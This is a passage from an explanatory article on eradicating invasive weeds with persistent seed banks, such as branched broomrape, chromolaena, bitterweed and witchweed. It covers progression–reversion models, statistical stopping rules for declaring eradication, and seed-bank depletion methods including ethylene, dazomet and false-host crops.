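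A clear year is also weaker evidence that the weed is gone when searchers can miss plants. In the paddock with 20 seeds, a crew that finds each plant 63 per cent of the time has a 68 per cent chance of recording a clear year, compared with 54 per cent for a crew that never misses. In simulations by Cacho and colleagues, a programme's success depended critically on how easy the plant was to detect, how well the treatment worked, how much labour was required and the weed's germination rate.

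### A model of progression and reversion

Most programmes do not know their sweep widths or how many seeds are in the ground, but they usually record whether anyone found a plant at each infestation each year. Panetta and colleagues built a model that uses those records, the area of each infestation and an assumed maximum seed lifetime to estimate how long a programme will take.

The model divides the infested land into active and monitored areas and updates both once a year. A fraction of the active area, the progression rate, moves into monitoring, and some of the monitored area reverts. The share that reverts depends on i, the number of years since anyone last found a plant there:

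R(i) = a + b ln i.

Here a is the reversion rate after one clear year, since ln 1 is zero, and b is negative and sets how quickly the rate falls as clear years accumulate. Monitored land that does not revert is monitored for another year. Land that has stayed clear for the assumed maximum seed lifetime is removed from the total, and the programme ends when no land remains in the total.

Panetta and colleagues estimated the rates from records for 1999 to 2008. For broomrape, a was 0.204 and b was −0.098, so about 20 per cent of the land reverted after one clear year and 5 per cent after five. For chromolaena, a was 0.323 and b was −0.174, which gives 32 per cent after one year and 4 per cent after five. They then ran the model 250 times for each weed, varying the rates at random to reflect their past fluctuation.

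The table gives their figures for both programmes. The three rows on hectares moving between phases come from applying the average rates to the 2008 areas for one year.

| | Branched broomrape | Chromolaena |
|---|---|---|
| Infested area in 2008 | 7,450 ha | 14,778 ha |
| Of which active | 1,634 ha | 13,276 ha |
| Mean yearly progression rate | 0.696 | 0.118 |
| Area progressing in the next year | 1,137 ha | 1,567 ha |
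| Area reverting in the next year | 620 ha | 228 ha |
| Active area a year later | about 1,120 ha | about 11,940 ha |
| Clear years required | 12 | 7 |
| Shortest possible time to finish after 2008 | 22 years | 23 years |
| Average forecast at past performance | 62 years | 248 years |

Broomrape crews were clearing active land quickly, but so much of it reverted that reverted land would make up more than half of the next year's active area. The programme could therefore save the most time by reducing reversions. For chromolaena, reverted land would make up only about 2 per cent of the next year's active area, because so little land had ever reached the monitoring phase. Even with no reversions, some 11,700 hectares would still have been active. The chromolaena programme needed a higher progression rate. Its highest annual rate was 0.139, and finishing within 60 years would have required about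 0.2.

The printed average of 0.118 for chromolaena appears to be too high. That is the rate for the last year alone, and the nine yearly rates in the paper average 0.085. If the 248-year forecast used 0.118, the correct average would imply an even longer one. The difference hardly affects the decision, since Panetta and colleagues already concluded that the weed could not be eradicated without a major improvement.

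Both minimum durations are much longer than the required number of consecutive clear years. One reason is that Panetta and colleagues found the minimums by varying the progression rate and *b* while keeping *a* fixed. Changing *b* does not affect the reversion rate after the first clear year, so some land reverts even in the best case.

The forecasts also depend on strong assumptions. The model assumes no new infestations, which made its forecasts optimistic for two weeds that crews were still finding in new places. It treats the share of infestations that progressed as the share of the total area that progressed, as if large infestations cleared as readily as small ones. The forecasts are too pessimistic in another respect, because the model returns an infestation to the active phase whenever a plant is found, even though a seedling killed before it seeds does the programme no harm and leaves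 one fewer seed in the bank. The reversion curves fit the records only loosely, especially for chromolaena.

An error in the assumed seed lifetime matters less in a very long programme. When Panetta and colleagues changed the assumed lifetime of broomrape seed by two years in either direction, the performance needed to finish in 25 years changed noticeably, but there was little difference for a 50-year programme. Over 50 years, land that keeps returning to the active phase accounts for much more of the programme's time.

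### Why broomrape kept coming back

Branched broomrape has no chlorophyll and lives on the roots of other plants. Its seeds germinate only if they have been moist for a while at a suitable temperature and then receive a chemical signal from a host's root, according to *Branched Broomrape Eradication Program 1992-2011*, a history from South Australia's primary industries department (PIRSA). The parasite grows underground until spring, when a pale flowering shoot comes up and sets seed within days.

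No practical survey schedule can keep up with a plant that seeds that fast, and spraying the shoots did not reliably stop them seeding. The programme instead relied on host denial, the removal of plants that the parasite feeds on. Farmers could keep a paddock free of hosts, or kill the hosts after the parasite had attached but before it came up. The second approach also uses up seed, but the window for it is narrow. Researchers learned to predict this window from the autumn rains and daily temperatures, and the programme hired aircraft to spray large areas within a couple of weeks.

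Host denial worked well in cereal crops, because cereals are not hosts and farmers were already spraying the broad-leaved weeds that are. It was much harder in pasture, where farmers want to keep their legumes and the hosts were difficult to kill without killing the legumes too. According to Panetta and colleagues, most reversions happened while paddocks were in pasture.

Keeping hosts out also makes a paddock look cleaner than it is. Broomrape seed germinates only near a host's root, so a paddock under a well-sprayed cereal crop can go years without a shoot while the seed stays alive in the soil. Surveyors noticed in 1999 that grazing and herbicides were hiding the weed. In 2003 the programme began a field trial to measure how fast the seed died out without hosts. At a site with loamy soil, the number of living seeds was nearly the same after four years as at the start. On a sandy rise,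 it had fallen moderately after three years and then appeared to go up. PIRSA concluded that the seed would not be gone in the expected 12 years and that 15 to 20 was more realistic, which would push eradication back to 2035.

### The end of the broomrape programme

Inspectors first found the current invasion in 1992, on farmland near Bowhill, and fumigated it. By the spring of 2000 they knew of 236 infestations. The programme then spent about A$42 million over roughly a decade, and each spring some 17 two-person teams surveyed about 7,800 paddocks. The teams still found new infestations every year, and by the end of 2011 the count had reached 852 paddocks and 72 roadside sites.

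Independent reviews in 2003, 2004, 2005 and 2008 all judged that eradicating branched broomrape was feasible, but a fifth in 2011, by a three-member panel that included Panetta, did not. The National Steering Committee for Branched Broomrape's *Transition to Management Plan for Branched Broomrape* (2012) reports the panel's finding that eradication was not technically feasible within the constraints of current or potential future investment, which is a judgement about money as well as biology. In 2011 the weed reappeared on 11.5 per cent of infested land, when the programme had needed that figure to be below 8 per cent.

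The case for funding eradication for decades more had also weakened. In March 2011 a genetic analysis in Europe identified the South Australian plant as a less aggressive relative of the crop pest governments thought they were fighting. Nobody had recorded significant crop losses in the quarantine area, and the feared bans on Australian grain had not happened. The panel could not find public benefits large enough to justify further government funding without a contribution from industry. It is hard to know how the review would have gone if broomrape had been destroying crops.

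The regional surveys stopped, and by mid-2014 the state had released all the remaining properties from quarantine. Farmers now manage the weed themselves, mostly through ordinary weed control in their crops. It remains a declared plant in South Australia, so landholders must by law control it and prevent its spread. PIRSA reported in 2022 that nobody had detected it in other regions of the state and that there was no sign of trouble in export or domestic markets.

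### Chromolaena in Queensland

Crews have far more time to act against chromolaena than against broomrape, because a young chromolaena plant grows for at least four months before it can seed. Chromolaena's low progression rate came mainly from missed and late visits. Panetta and colleagues report that crews did not visit some sites consistently and could not treat others in time, so plants there probably seeded freely. They also report that the annual surveys took place between May and July, when chromolaena is already coming into flower. The herbicides then in use did not reliably stop flowering plants from producing viable seed. Better herbicides and a doubled budget came only towards the end of the 2000s.

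The weed was also spread very thinly. Australia's official notice on the International Plant Protection Convention's website, *Siam weed in Queensland, Australia transitions to management* (2013), gives the known infested area as only 159 hectares, scattered over more than 400 kilometres between Mossman and Townsville. Panetta and colleagues' figure of 14,778 hectares is much larger because they included all the land within 200 metres of the outermost plants. On that basis, a single isolated plant counts as about 12.5 hectares, which fairly reflects how much searching it requires.

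Governments decided in 2012 to stop trying to eradicate the weed. The official reason was that crews could not confidently establish how far it had spread across the catchments of north Queensland. The model had left that problem out by assuming that every infestation was already mapped. FNQROC, a regional group of councils, put more of the blame on funding. Its *Natural Asset Management* (2012) puts the total national investment at about A$7 million over 17 years, starting at A$167,000 a year, and describes more than ten years of inadequate resources as a fundamental failing. The two explanations are compatible, since finding the limits of an invasion takes many hours of searching. But broomrape also kept turning up in new paddocks, even though it received about six times as much money.

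A national strategy to limit the spread and damage of Siam weed (*Chromolaena odorata*) began in August 2013. Queensland law now lists the weed as restricted, and landholders and local land managers are the ones who manage it. Green (2017), in *Siam weed (Chromolaena odorata) the recent past and options for the future!*, reported that it was expanding around its known sites and had appeared in several catchments previously thought to be free of it. In 2019 it was found in the Northern Territory for the first time. Two years of surveys there found plants only within about 10 kilometres of the original site, apart from two small roadside patches. Price (2023), in *Siam weed and the Dust Devils*, considered eradication ambitious but feasible if there were no other infestations there, and described a debate over how best to use limited survey resources to check.

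### Tracking progress

A manager needs to know early whether a programme is failing to find infestations or failing to clear the ones it has found. In 2007, Panetta and Lawes introduced a graph for this purpose, the eradograph, using broomrape as their example. It plotted a measure of delimitation against the average time since crews last found a plant at each infestation. The delimitation measure combined hectares with logarithms of hectares, so its values had no clear meaning.

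In *Improving decisions for invasive species management*, Burgman, McCarthy and colleagues plot two curves against the total area ever found infested. The first is the area of new infestation found in a year divided by the area searched. The second is the number of clear years required minus the average number achieved so far. In a successful programme, both curves fall towards zero. If the first rises, the programme should consider searching more. If the second rises, it should consider putting more effort into control.

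By the second measure, the 2008 records show that broomrape land had been clear for an area-weighted average of 2.8 of the required 12 years. Chromolaena land had averaged about four months of the required seven years, after more than a decade of work.

The average number of years that infestations have been clear can hide one that is still active. Burgman and colleagues compare two infestations that have both been clear for seven years with a pair in which one has been clear for 14 years and the other still has plants. Both pairs average seven years, but only the second is certain to need more work. The measure also counts every year without a sighting as clear, even if a crew overlooked plants or a parasite had no hosts that year.

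Queensland's current tropical weeds programme tracks progression and reversion for individual one-hectare squares. *Progress of the National Tropical Weeds Eradication Program* (Brooks and Erbacher 2025) describes an additional measure, the reproductive relapse, in which crews discover a mature plant in a square where they had found the weed in an earlier year. This separates reversions that may have added seed to the bank from those in which a crew found a seedling before it matured. Miconia occupies more than 1,200 of these squares, and reversions and new finds nearby have largely offset progress elsewhere. But in the three years to June 2024, crews found mature plants in no more than 0.3 per cent of known squares a year. Brooks and Erbacher infer that the seedlings are coming from seed that was in the ground before the infestations were discovered.

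## When to stop looking and declare eradication

Managers cannot observe when the last seed in the soil dies. They have to base the decision to stop surveying on a run of absent surveys, meaning surveys that find nothing. The criterion they use is their stopping rule.

Managers can stop searching while the species survives or continue after it has gone, and Rout (2017), in *Declaring Eradication of an Invasive Species*, describes the consequences of both mistakes. If they stop too early, the species can spread unnoticed and do a lot of damage before the government pays for a second campaign. Waiting longer makes this less likely but wastes more money on searches if the weed has already gone. Regan, McCarthy and colleagues (2006), in *Optimal eradication*, dismiss complete certainty as fanciful because crews miss plants and seeds persist. Every stopping rule therefore has some risk of being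 wrong, and the rules differ mainly in how they set that risk.

### Waiting a fixed number of years

The simplest rule is to count clear years. Managers of animal pests often declare success after two years without a detection, and weed managers often wait three to five. Other weed programmes wait for as long as they believe the seeds can live, which is how broomrape came to need 12 clear years and chromolaena seven. (The American programme against witchweed, another root parasite, releases land on a points system instead.)

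A fixed waiting period is easy to explain to a farmer whose land is in quarantine, and it sometimes fits the species' biology well. In January 2000, mouse-ear hawkweed turned up in the Tasmanian midlands in three patches totalling about 60 square metres. Its seeds are fairly short-lived, so weed scientists expected three to five years of monitoring to be enough.

However, counting years doesn't measure how thoroughly people searched. Five years with one hurried visit each count the same as five years of monthly searches. The wait also doesn't depend on the harm a surviving weed could do, so it is the same for a minor nuisance as for a plant that could ruin a crop. Russell, Binnie and colleagues (2017) call such waiting periods arbitrary. They simulated rodent eradications on islands and argue that a grid of detection devices, combined with a statistical model, could confirm success sooner.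 This approach is more promising for rats than for weeds because dormant seeds don't move around or breed as surviving rats do.

Even a very long wait can mislead if nothing during it would have made the seeds germinate. The Weed Science Society of America's *Decades Old Weed Seeds Trigger New Outbreak of Devastating Plant Parasite* (2012) describes a Californian tomato field where branched broomrape appeared in the early 1980s. The authorities treated the field aggressively and quarantined it, but the parasite quickly returned when tomatoes were planted in the same spot more than two decades later. The society attributes this to old seed in the soil. Fresh seed could have arrived on machinery, but the parasite's return to the same spot as soon as a host was available makes old seed the more likely explanation. For a parasite like this, it would make more sense to count only the years when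 a suitable host was growing towards the waiting period.

### Setting a probability threshold

In June 2009, a conservation group began removing feral cats from San Nicolas Island in California. When the cats stopped turning up, the managers wanted to know how much more monitoring they needed before declaring the island clear. In such cases, managers can calculate the probability that the species has gone and stop monitoring once it passes a threshold, typically 95 or 99 per cent.

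The calculation needs two numbers. The prior is the probability that the species had already gone before the confirming surveys began. The sensitivity is the chance that those surveys would find a survivor if there were one. If the surveys find nothing, and if crews never mistake another species for the target,

P(absent) = prior ÷ [1 − sensitivity × (1 − prior)].

To illustrate the formula, suppose 100 sites have been treated and each has a prior probability of 0.5 of being clear, so about 50 are clear and 50 still have survivors. Surveys with a sensitivity of 0.9 find survivors at 45 of those 50. That leaves 55 sites with no detections, of which 50 are clear, so the probability that such a site is clear is 50/55, or 0.91.

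The answer is close to the sensitivity only by coincidence. If the treatment had been poor and the prior were 0.2, the same surveys would give a 0.71 probability of eradication. A manager who reports only that a search had a 90 per cent chance of finding any survivor hasn't said how likely it is that the weed has gone, because that also depends on the prior.

Rearranging the formula gives the sensitivity that a programme needs to reach its target:

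| Prior | Sensitivity needed for 95% | Sensitivity needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 99% |
| 0.8 | 79% | 96% |
| 0.9 | 53% | 91% |

A crew can also gain confidence over several surveys, because the result of one becomes the prior for the next. If the probability of absence starts at 0.5 and each yearly survey has a sensitivity of 0.6, the probability rises to 0.71 after one clear year, then to 0.86, 0.94 and 0.98. This assumes that each survey has an independent chance of finding a survivor. The assumption fails if the last plant is growing on a ledge that nobody climbs to, because every survey will miss it.

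Choosing the prior is difficult. Managers can base it on expert opinion, the results of similar programmes or a simulation of the control work, and the table shows how much the result depends on it. The experts who know a programme best may also have run it, which could bias their estimates. Managers also have to choose the threshold for declaring eradication, because the formula does not determine what error rate is acceptable. At 95 per cent, about one declaration in 20 will be wrong.

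### Clearing one zone at a time

Large programmes usually divide the land into zones and move crews on as each one is cleared. If ten zones each have a 95 per cent chance of being clear, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are clear is about 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰). To be 95 per cent sure that the whole area is clear, the programme would need about 99.5 per cent confidence in each zone.

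The risk of declaring eradication too early grows with the number of zones. If the broomrape programme had released each of its 852 infested paddocks at 95 per cent confidence, it should have expected about 43 of them to be still infested. To be 95 per cent sure that every paddock was clear, it would have needed 99.994 per cent confidence in each, which no survey could realistically provide.

The errors are unlikely to be independent. A programme that underestimates how long the seeds live will make the same mistake in every zone. The chance that all ten zones are clear is then somewhat higher than 0.60, but if one declaration fails, several others probably will too.

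The usual remedy is cheap monitoring of released zones, often through reports from the public. *Seek and you shall find*, an account of early detection in Queensland, describes a network of 1,800 volunteers trained to recognise and report particular weeds. For animals, statisticians can account for survivors becoming easier to notice as they breed over the years, but a buried seed becomes no easier to notice while it is dormant. The public is most likely to spot the weed after it has grown and spread, and by then it has probably added new seed to the soil.

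### The cheapest time to stop

Regan and colleagues object to setting either thresholds or waiting periods arbitrarily. They recommend surveying until the expected cost of another year of surveys outweighs the expected benefit. The best number of surveys to complete without finding the weed before stopping depends on what surveys cost, how easily crews find the weed, how likely it is to persist, and how much damage it would do if it escaped.

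A simplified version of this trade-off fits on one line. Let C be the cost of a year's surveys and E the cost of an escape. Let r be the chance that a weed present this year is still there next year and that nobody has found it in between. This is the chance that it persists multiplied by the chance that the crew misses it. If d years pass after the last find, the chance that the weed has lasted all that time undetected is r^d, so the expected cost of planning to stop after d absent surveys is roughly

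C·d + E·r^d.

The first term rises with every extra year and the second falls. The total is lowest when

d = ln[E × (−ln r) / C] / (−ln r).

This version leaves out the cost of starting again when a crew finds a plant. It also treats all the damage from an escape as a single sum. The table gives the cheapest whole number of years for two costs of escape.

| r | Years if an escape costs 100 times a year's surveys | Years if it costs 1,000 times | Chance that the weed outlasts the first plan undetected |
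|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 5 | 0.8% |
| 0.4 | 5 | 7 | 1% |
| 0.8 | 14 | 24 | 4% |
| 0.98 | 35 | 149 | 49% |

A conspicuous plant with short-lived seeds would be near the top of the table, but a weed with a persistent seed bank has to be further down, however good the search crew is. When only one seed is left, r is at least as high as the seed's annual survival, because a seed that stays alive in the soil for another year will go undetected.

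The bottom row uses the annual survival that Conn and colleagues measured for American dragonhead. There, the cheaper plan stops after 35 years, even though the weed has about an even chance of lasting that long undetected. If an escape cost only 40 times as much as a year's surveys, the cheapest plan would be not to survey at all. The arithmetic is sound, but a government that follows it is giving up on eradication and would mislead people by announcing success. The review that ended the broomrape programme weighed costs against benefits in a similar way and openly recommended a move to management.

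Regan and colleagues derived a rule of thumb for the best time to stop looking. It agreed well with the exact optimum, which they found using stochastic dynamic programming, a method that works backwards from the last possible decision. They then applied their approach to a weed that Queensland had already declared eradicated.

### Bitterweed in Queensland

Bitterweed (*Helenium amarum*) is a small yellow-flowered annual from the south-eastern United States and Mexico. It poisons livestock and taints cows' milk. It was first found in south-eastern Queensland in 1953, on a site of about 50 hectares with outlying patches about a kilometre away. The eradication programme took 39 years.

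It took that long partly because the seeds travelled far and partly because plants growing in poor conditions were hard to find. Queensland Government's *Bitterweed* notes that a plant only 5 cm tall can flower and tends to go unnoticed among other vegetation. A decade after the programme ended, weed scientists still did not know how long the seeds lived, so a wait based on the longest seed lifetime would have been guesswork. Non-dormant seeds that need light can survive for years if buried, so the state's description of mature seeds as non-dormant and quick to germinate in sunlight does not establish how long they live.

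Rout and McCarthy (2008) report in a conference paper, *Using sighting records to declare eradication of an invasive species*, that the recommended stopping time for bitterweed under Regan and colleagues' method was three years of surveys that found no plants. The programme waited longer than this. Regan and colleagues judged the programme's stopping time to be precautionary across the range of values they considered plausible.

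It is not entirely clear whether bitterweed is gone from Queensland. According to Brisbane City Council's *Bitter weed*, the plant was not thought to be in Australia when the state drafted its Biosecurity Act of 2014. Two Queensland Government pages give it different legal classifications. *Bitterweed* lists it as restricted, while *Bitter weed* lists it as prohibited. Both government pages say it is "only known to exist" at a single location near Mount Tarampa, in the Lockyer Valley. Neither mentions a find after the programme ended, so the wording may describe the old infestation. This evidence does not establish either that eradication failed or that the programme stopped at the right time.

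### Using the record of past finds

To use Regan and colleagues' method, a manager needs estimates of how easily crews find the weed and how likely it is to persist. A manager who lacks those estimates can use the dates of past finds instead. *Using sighting records to declare eradication of an invasive species* (Rout, Salomon and McCarthy, 2009) also minimises expected cost, but uses those dates to calculate the chance that the weed survives.

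To judge whether a weed is gone, researchers have used an equation that the statistician Andrew Solow published in 1993. It assumes that people find the species at a constant average rate as long as it is present. If a weed that turned up regularly for 20 years then goes unseen for ten, either it is gone or the searchers have been unusually unlucky. The more often they found it before, the less plausible bad luck becomes.

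Suppose that there have been n finds, that the last came t years after the record began, and that the record is now T years long. Solow's equation compares how well the dates fit a species that is still present with how well they fit one that disappeared at some unknown point in the record. The ratio between the two is

B = (n − 1) / [(T/t)^(n−1) − 1].

If the prior chance of survival is 50 per cent, the chance that the species is still present is B/(B + 1). For a weed found eight times in 20 years, this gives:

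| Clear years since the last find | Chance that the weed is still present |
|---|---|
| 3 | 81% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 30% |
| 15 | 12% |
| 20 | 5% |

If searchers had found the weed only three times in those 20 years, ten clear years would still leave a 62 per cent chance that it was present.

These probabilities fall slowly, as they did for bitterweed. Using the same data as Regan and colleagues, Rout and McCarthy found that the programme should declare eradication after 11 years of surveys that found no plants, not three. The results differed because Solow's equation gave a much higher probability that bitterweed was still present than Regan and colleagues' model did. Approximation did not cause the difference, since all three of Rout and McCarthy's solution methods gave 11 years.

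Neither figure is clearly the right one. The 3-year figure uses what people knew about the plant and the surveys, but it is only as good as those estimates. The 11-year figure needs fewer estimates, but it depends on a constant rate of finds, which is doubtful for a weed that a programme is trying to eliminate. As crews kill plants and the seed bank shrinks, finds should become rarer even while the weed is still there, so a long gap is weaker evidence that it has gone. When Rout, Salomon and McCarthy allowed the rate to decline, their rule of thumb generally required even more surveys without a find.

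If a programme stops controlling a population, the population might grow, and people would then find it more often. Caley and Barry (2014), in *Quantifying Extinction Probabilities from Sighting Records*, developed methods for records in which the sighting rate is neither constant nor declining. The number of finds also depends on search effort. If a programme halves its survey budget, it will probably record fewer finds, and in an equation that uses only the dates of finds, the drop will count as evidence that the weed is disappearing.

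### Why clear surveys reveal so little about the last seeds

A survey that finds no plants is evidence that the seeds are gone only to the extent that living seeds would have produced visible plants by then. A nearly empty seed bank, like the one in the paddock with 20 seeds, often produces no visible plants.

We again assume that a living seed has a 3 per cent chance of coming up in a given year, and that the crew never misses a plant. We also assume that, before the survey, the site is equally likely to hold the number of seeds in the first column or none.

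| Living seeds, if there are any | Chance that the survey finds a plant | Chance that the site is empty after a clear year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 95% |
| 20 | 46% | 65% |
| 5 | 14% | 54% |
| 1 | 3% | 51% |

One year in which surveys find no plants is good evidence against a bank of 100 seeds but almost none against a single seed. Surveys become less sensitive as the bank empties, so they provide the least information when the manager most needs to know whether any seeds are left. A programme that measured sensitivity by how well crews find growing plants would enter 0.9 in the formula, when the correct value for the last seed is 0.03.

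Repeating the survey adds little confidence by itself that a site is empty. Suppose the site is equally likely to be empty or to hold a single live seed. If that seed could never die in the soil, ten clear years would raise the chance that the site is empty only from 50 to 58 per cent. If the seed's annual survival is 0.8, ten clear years raise it to 94 per cent. Most of the extra confidence comes from the assumption that a seed would probably have died by then, which no surveyor has observed. If annual survival is actually 0.9, the chance rises to only 81 per cent.

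For a weed with a persistent seed bank, the decision to stop depends heavily on the estimate of annual seed survival. That estimate is subject to the problems of burial trials, and a small share of seeds may live much longer than the rest. Even after ten years of surveys that find no plants, the conclusion that the seeds are dead depends mostly on the burial trial. The surveys are still necessary because they catch the occasional seedling before it sets seed.

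Soil cores can track the decline of a dense seed bank, but they are almost useless for finding the last few seeds. If 100 living seeds are scattered over a hectare and a team takes 100 cores, each with a surface area of 50 square centimetres, the cores cover half a square metre in total. The chance that they contain even one seed is about 0.5 per cent.

### When nobody knows the numbers

Programmes seldom have good figures for the detection and seed survival inputs that all of these calculations need, and nobody can say with much confidence what an escaped weed would cost. A precise stopping date based on three guesses may look more scientific than a five-year wait but be no more reliable.

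Rout, Thompson and McCarthy (2009), in *Robust decisions for declaring eradication of invasive species*, point out that two early methods, Regan and colleagues' and one based on sighting records, did not account for uncertainty. They looked for decisions that remain sound when the estimates are wrong, rather than the stopping time that is best for one set of estimates. Later models of the probability of absence take ranges as inputs instead of single values, so they give a wide range of results when detection is poorly understood.

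Detection is probably the easiest of the three inputs to improve. A programme can run search trials and record how many known plants its crews find in a given time. Researchers have also related detection rates to the plant's traits and the observer's experience, and a new programme can use those findings as a starting point.

The cost of failure is harder to estimate, because a government can work out what a second campaign would cost but cannot easily put a price on the loss of a native species or damage to its own reputation. Many managers therefore focus on avoiding a false declaration, whatever the extra surveys cost. One proposed compromise is to include an explicit degree of risk aversion in the calculation, so that others can see how cautious the manager has chosen to be.

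The effect of misjudging the cost of escape depends on the weed. In the simplified cost model, raising that cost tenfold adds about 2.5 years of surveys when r is 0.4 and about ten years when r is 0.8. A very rough estimate of the cost is therefore enough for a conspicuous plant with short-lived seeds. The estimate needs to be much more accurate for a plant with a persistent seed bank, for which the estimate of r is also likely to be worse.

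Managers who use a fixed wait still need these numbers. In the same model, five years is the cheapest wait if r is 0.4 and an escape would cost 100 times as much as a year's surveys, so a manager who waits five years out of habit is assuming something similar. If the weed's seeds actually have an annual survival of 0.8, the model recommends waiting at least 14 years. Any seed left at the last find would have about a one-in-three chance of still being alive if surveys stopped after five years.

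## Ways to empty a seed bank faster

Lowering the annual survival of buried seeds is the best way to shorten the wait for them to die. Cutting survival from 0.8 to 0.5 takes about 42 years off the wait for a bank of a million seeds. A crew can do this by killing seeds where they lie or by making them germinate where the seedlings cannot reproduce.

With most weeds, the second approach means tilling or watering the soil and killing whatever comes up, but this misses seeds that stay dormant. Parasitic weeds are more vulnerable because people can imitate the chemical signal that makes their seeds germinate. Much of the evidence comes from witchweed (*Striga asiatica*), a small plant from Africa and Asia that lives on the roots of grasses such as corn, sorghum, rice and sugarcane. The United States has been trying to eradicate it since the 1950s, and Australia since 2015.

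### Germination without a host

A witchweed seed is about a quarter of a millimetre long, and its seedling dies unless it attaches to a host's root within a few days. According to the US Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service's environmental assessment *Witchweed Eradication Program in North and South Carolina* (2020), host roots release chemicals called strigolactones, which trigger germination and draw the seedling's root towards the host. The seed takes one to two weeks to respond, a period known as conditioning.

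Ethylene, the gas that ripens fruit, also makes the seeds of some parasitic weeds germinate once warmth and moisture have conditioned them. If crews inject it into soil where no host is growing, the seedlings starve, which is why weed scientists call the technique suicidal germination. In Queensland, a tractor pulled metal tines that released 2 kilograms of gas per hectare at a depth of 15 to 30 centimetres, and crews also had a hand-held injector. One treatment cannot empty the seed bank, because the gas has no effect on seeds that have been too dry or too cold. Treatment can also make the infestation worse if crews have left host grasses alive, because some of the seedlings will find a root.

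Planting a false host can also empty the seed bank. Soybean roots release a chemical that makes witchweed germinate, but witchweed cannot grow on them. Smith, Birch and Vitelli (2025), in *Ding Dong the Witch Is (Nearly) Dead*, explain that the longer the crop stays alive, the more seeds its roots are likely to meet, so the Queensland programme grew soybean continuously. The method works only as deep as the roots grow, and farmers have to give up their usual crop. All the sugarcane had to be removed from the quarantined land, according to Plant Health Australia's *Eradication of red witchweed on track*.

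A catch crop is a true host that crews grow so that witchweed germinates, attaches and comes up where they can destroy it. The Queensland programme planted corn among the soybean. Witchweed cannot emerge on soybean, so the corn also showed whether any living seed was left. Host denial against broomrape did not reveal surviving seed in this way. If crews overlook a witchweed plant on the corn, it can mature two to four weeks after it emerges and shed seed, with estimates of how many ranging from 50,000 to 500,000. Crews therefore checked the corn every five to ten days, which takes a lot of labour.

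Chemists can also make imitations of strigolactones, such as GR24, the best known. In principle, a farmer could water one into an empty field and match ethylene's effect without injection equipment. But these compounds are expensive to make and break down quickly in soil, and both witchweed programmes have relied on ethylene.

### Fumigants and heat

Dazomet, a fumigant spread on the soil as a dry powder, kills seeds directly. In *Monitoring Striga asiatica (Orobanchaceae) seedbank for eradication success*, Williams, Riding and Vitelli measured how deep it works. They buried witchweed seed, 92.5 per cent of it alive, on infested farms in Queensland in July 2016. They dug some of it up later that year, after some of the sites had been treated once with dazomet.

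| Depth | Seeds alive after one dazomet treatment | Seeds alive at sites without dazomet |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | 8.8% | no samples |
| 10 cm | 19.5% | 47.7% |
| 30 cm | 38.2% | 49.8% |
| 50 cm | 46.0% | 50.1% |

The difference between the columns suggests that dazomet killed about 59 per cent of the seeds that would otherwise have survived at 10 cm, 23 per cent at 30 cm and 8 per cent at 50 cm. These figures are rough because the two groups of sites may have differed in other ways. Depth also slows natural losses. Smith and colleagues cite an earlier study in which witchweed seed lasted up to 14 years at 152 cm but less than nine years at 30 cm.

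Repeated treatments do better. In Queensland trials, applying dazomet once a year for three years reduced seed viability to 5 per cent. Where crews only used herbicide to keep the soil free of hosts, viability was 28 per cent after three years. If nearly all the seeds were alive at the start, these results imply that about 37 per cent survived each year with dazomet and 65 per cent with herbicide. At those rates, a bank of a million seeds would take about 14 years to fall to one with dazomet and about 33 with herbicide.

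Fumigants kill much of the other life in the soil, and crews must clear the ground of crops first. The American programmes have used methyl bromide, a gas that damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, has ended most uses of it but exempts quarantine work.

Fire kills seeds on the surface, but soil insulates so well that seeds a few centimetres down usually survive. When Queensland crews find a witchweed plant, they burn a two-metre square around it, then apply dazomet under a tarpaulin to kill the seeds below. In species with hard-coated seeds, the heat can make buried seeds germinate, which can use up much of the seed bank if crews come back to kill the seedlings. Otherwise, the fire will have produced a new stand of the weed.

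Steam can kill seeds, and so can clear plastic sheeting, which traps the sun's heat. Both work mainly in the top layer of soil, and the cost of fuel or plastic limits them to small areas.

### Witchweed in the Carolinas

Witchweed was first detected in the western hemisphere in July 1956, in a corn field in Columbus County, North Carolina. Iverson, Westbrooks and colleagues (2011) report in *Overview and status of the witchweed (Striga asiatica) eradication program* that over 432,000 acres (about 175,000 hectares) have been found infested since then. The weed had reached 38 counties in North and South Carolina, and officials feared that it would spread to the Midwest's Corn Belt. Congress began funding eradication in 1957 and, according to APHIS's *Witchweed*, still funds it.

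When treatment began in 1959, 2,4-D was the only herbicide available for witchweed in corn. Paraquat followed a few years later, and several others after 1964. Farmers also tilled their fields after harvest to destroy grasses that could host witchweed. These methods stopped plants from setting seed but did not reduce the existing seed bank, which remained untreated until researchers discovered the effect of ethylene. By 2011 the programme had cleared more than 99 per cent of the infested land.

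The remaining land has been much harder to clear. APHIS's draft map *2024 Witchweed Regulated Area* (July 2024) divides it into infested sites, where eradication work continues, and released sites, where crews still survey to confirm that the seed bank is exhausted.

| | Infested | Released but still surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| North Carolina | 970.1 acres (74 sites) | 999.6 acres (119 sites) |
| South Carolina | 211.8 acres (18 sites) | 349.5 acres (35 sites) |
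| Total | 1,181.9 acres (92 sites) | 1,349.1 acres (154 sites) |

North Carolina's agriculture department (NCDA&CS) uses points to decide a field's status. According to its *2024 Annual Report*, a field counts as infested until it has five points and then as released. At the end of the process, the department terminates the field, meaning that it considers the weed eradicated there and stops surveying. An infested field may therefore already have some of the points it needs for release. Of the state's 941 infested acres in 2024, 811 had at least two.

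According to APHIS's *PPQ 2025 Annual Report*, which has the latest federal figures, crews surveyed more than 20,000 acres in the 2025 fiscal year and found witchweed on four new or reinfested acres. The report gives the regulated area as 2,530 acres, down from 440,226. The same 2,530 figure appears in the federal order that APHIS (2024) issued in July 2024, so it may be out of date. The order listed 1,969 acres in North Carolina, whereas the state's total for 2024 was 1,742.

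The infested area has shrunk slowly. NCDA&CS's *Witchweed Eradication Project* lists 1,119 infested acres in North Carolina in December 2018, so the area fell by 16 per cent over the next six years. One reason is that witchweed sometimes reappears on released land. Williams and colleagues report that the programme was returning about 40 hectares a year to landholders while taking back a similar area.

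This could still be consistent with a 1992 review by the weed scientist R. E. Eplee, which Smith and colleagues cite for the claim that witchweed later turned up on less than 1 per cent of released sites. One per cent of the 175,000 hectares released is 1,750 hectares, enough for 40 hectares of returns a year for more than four decades.

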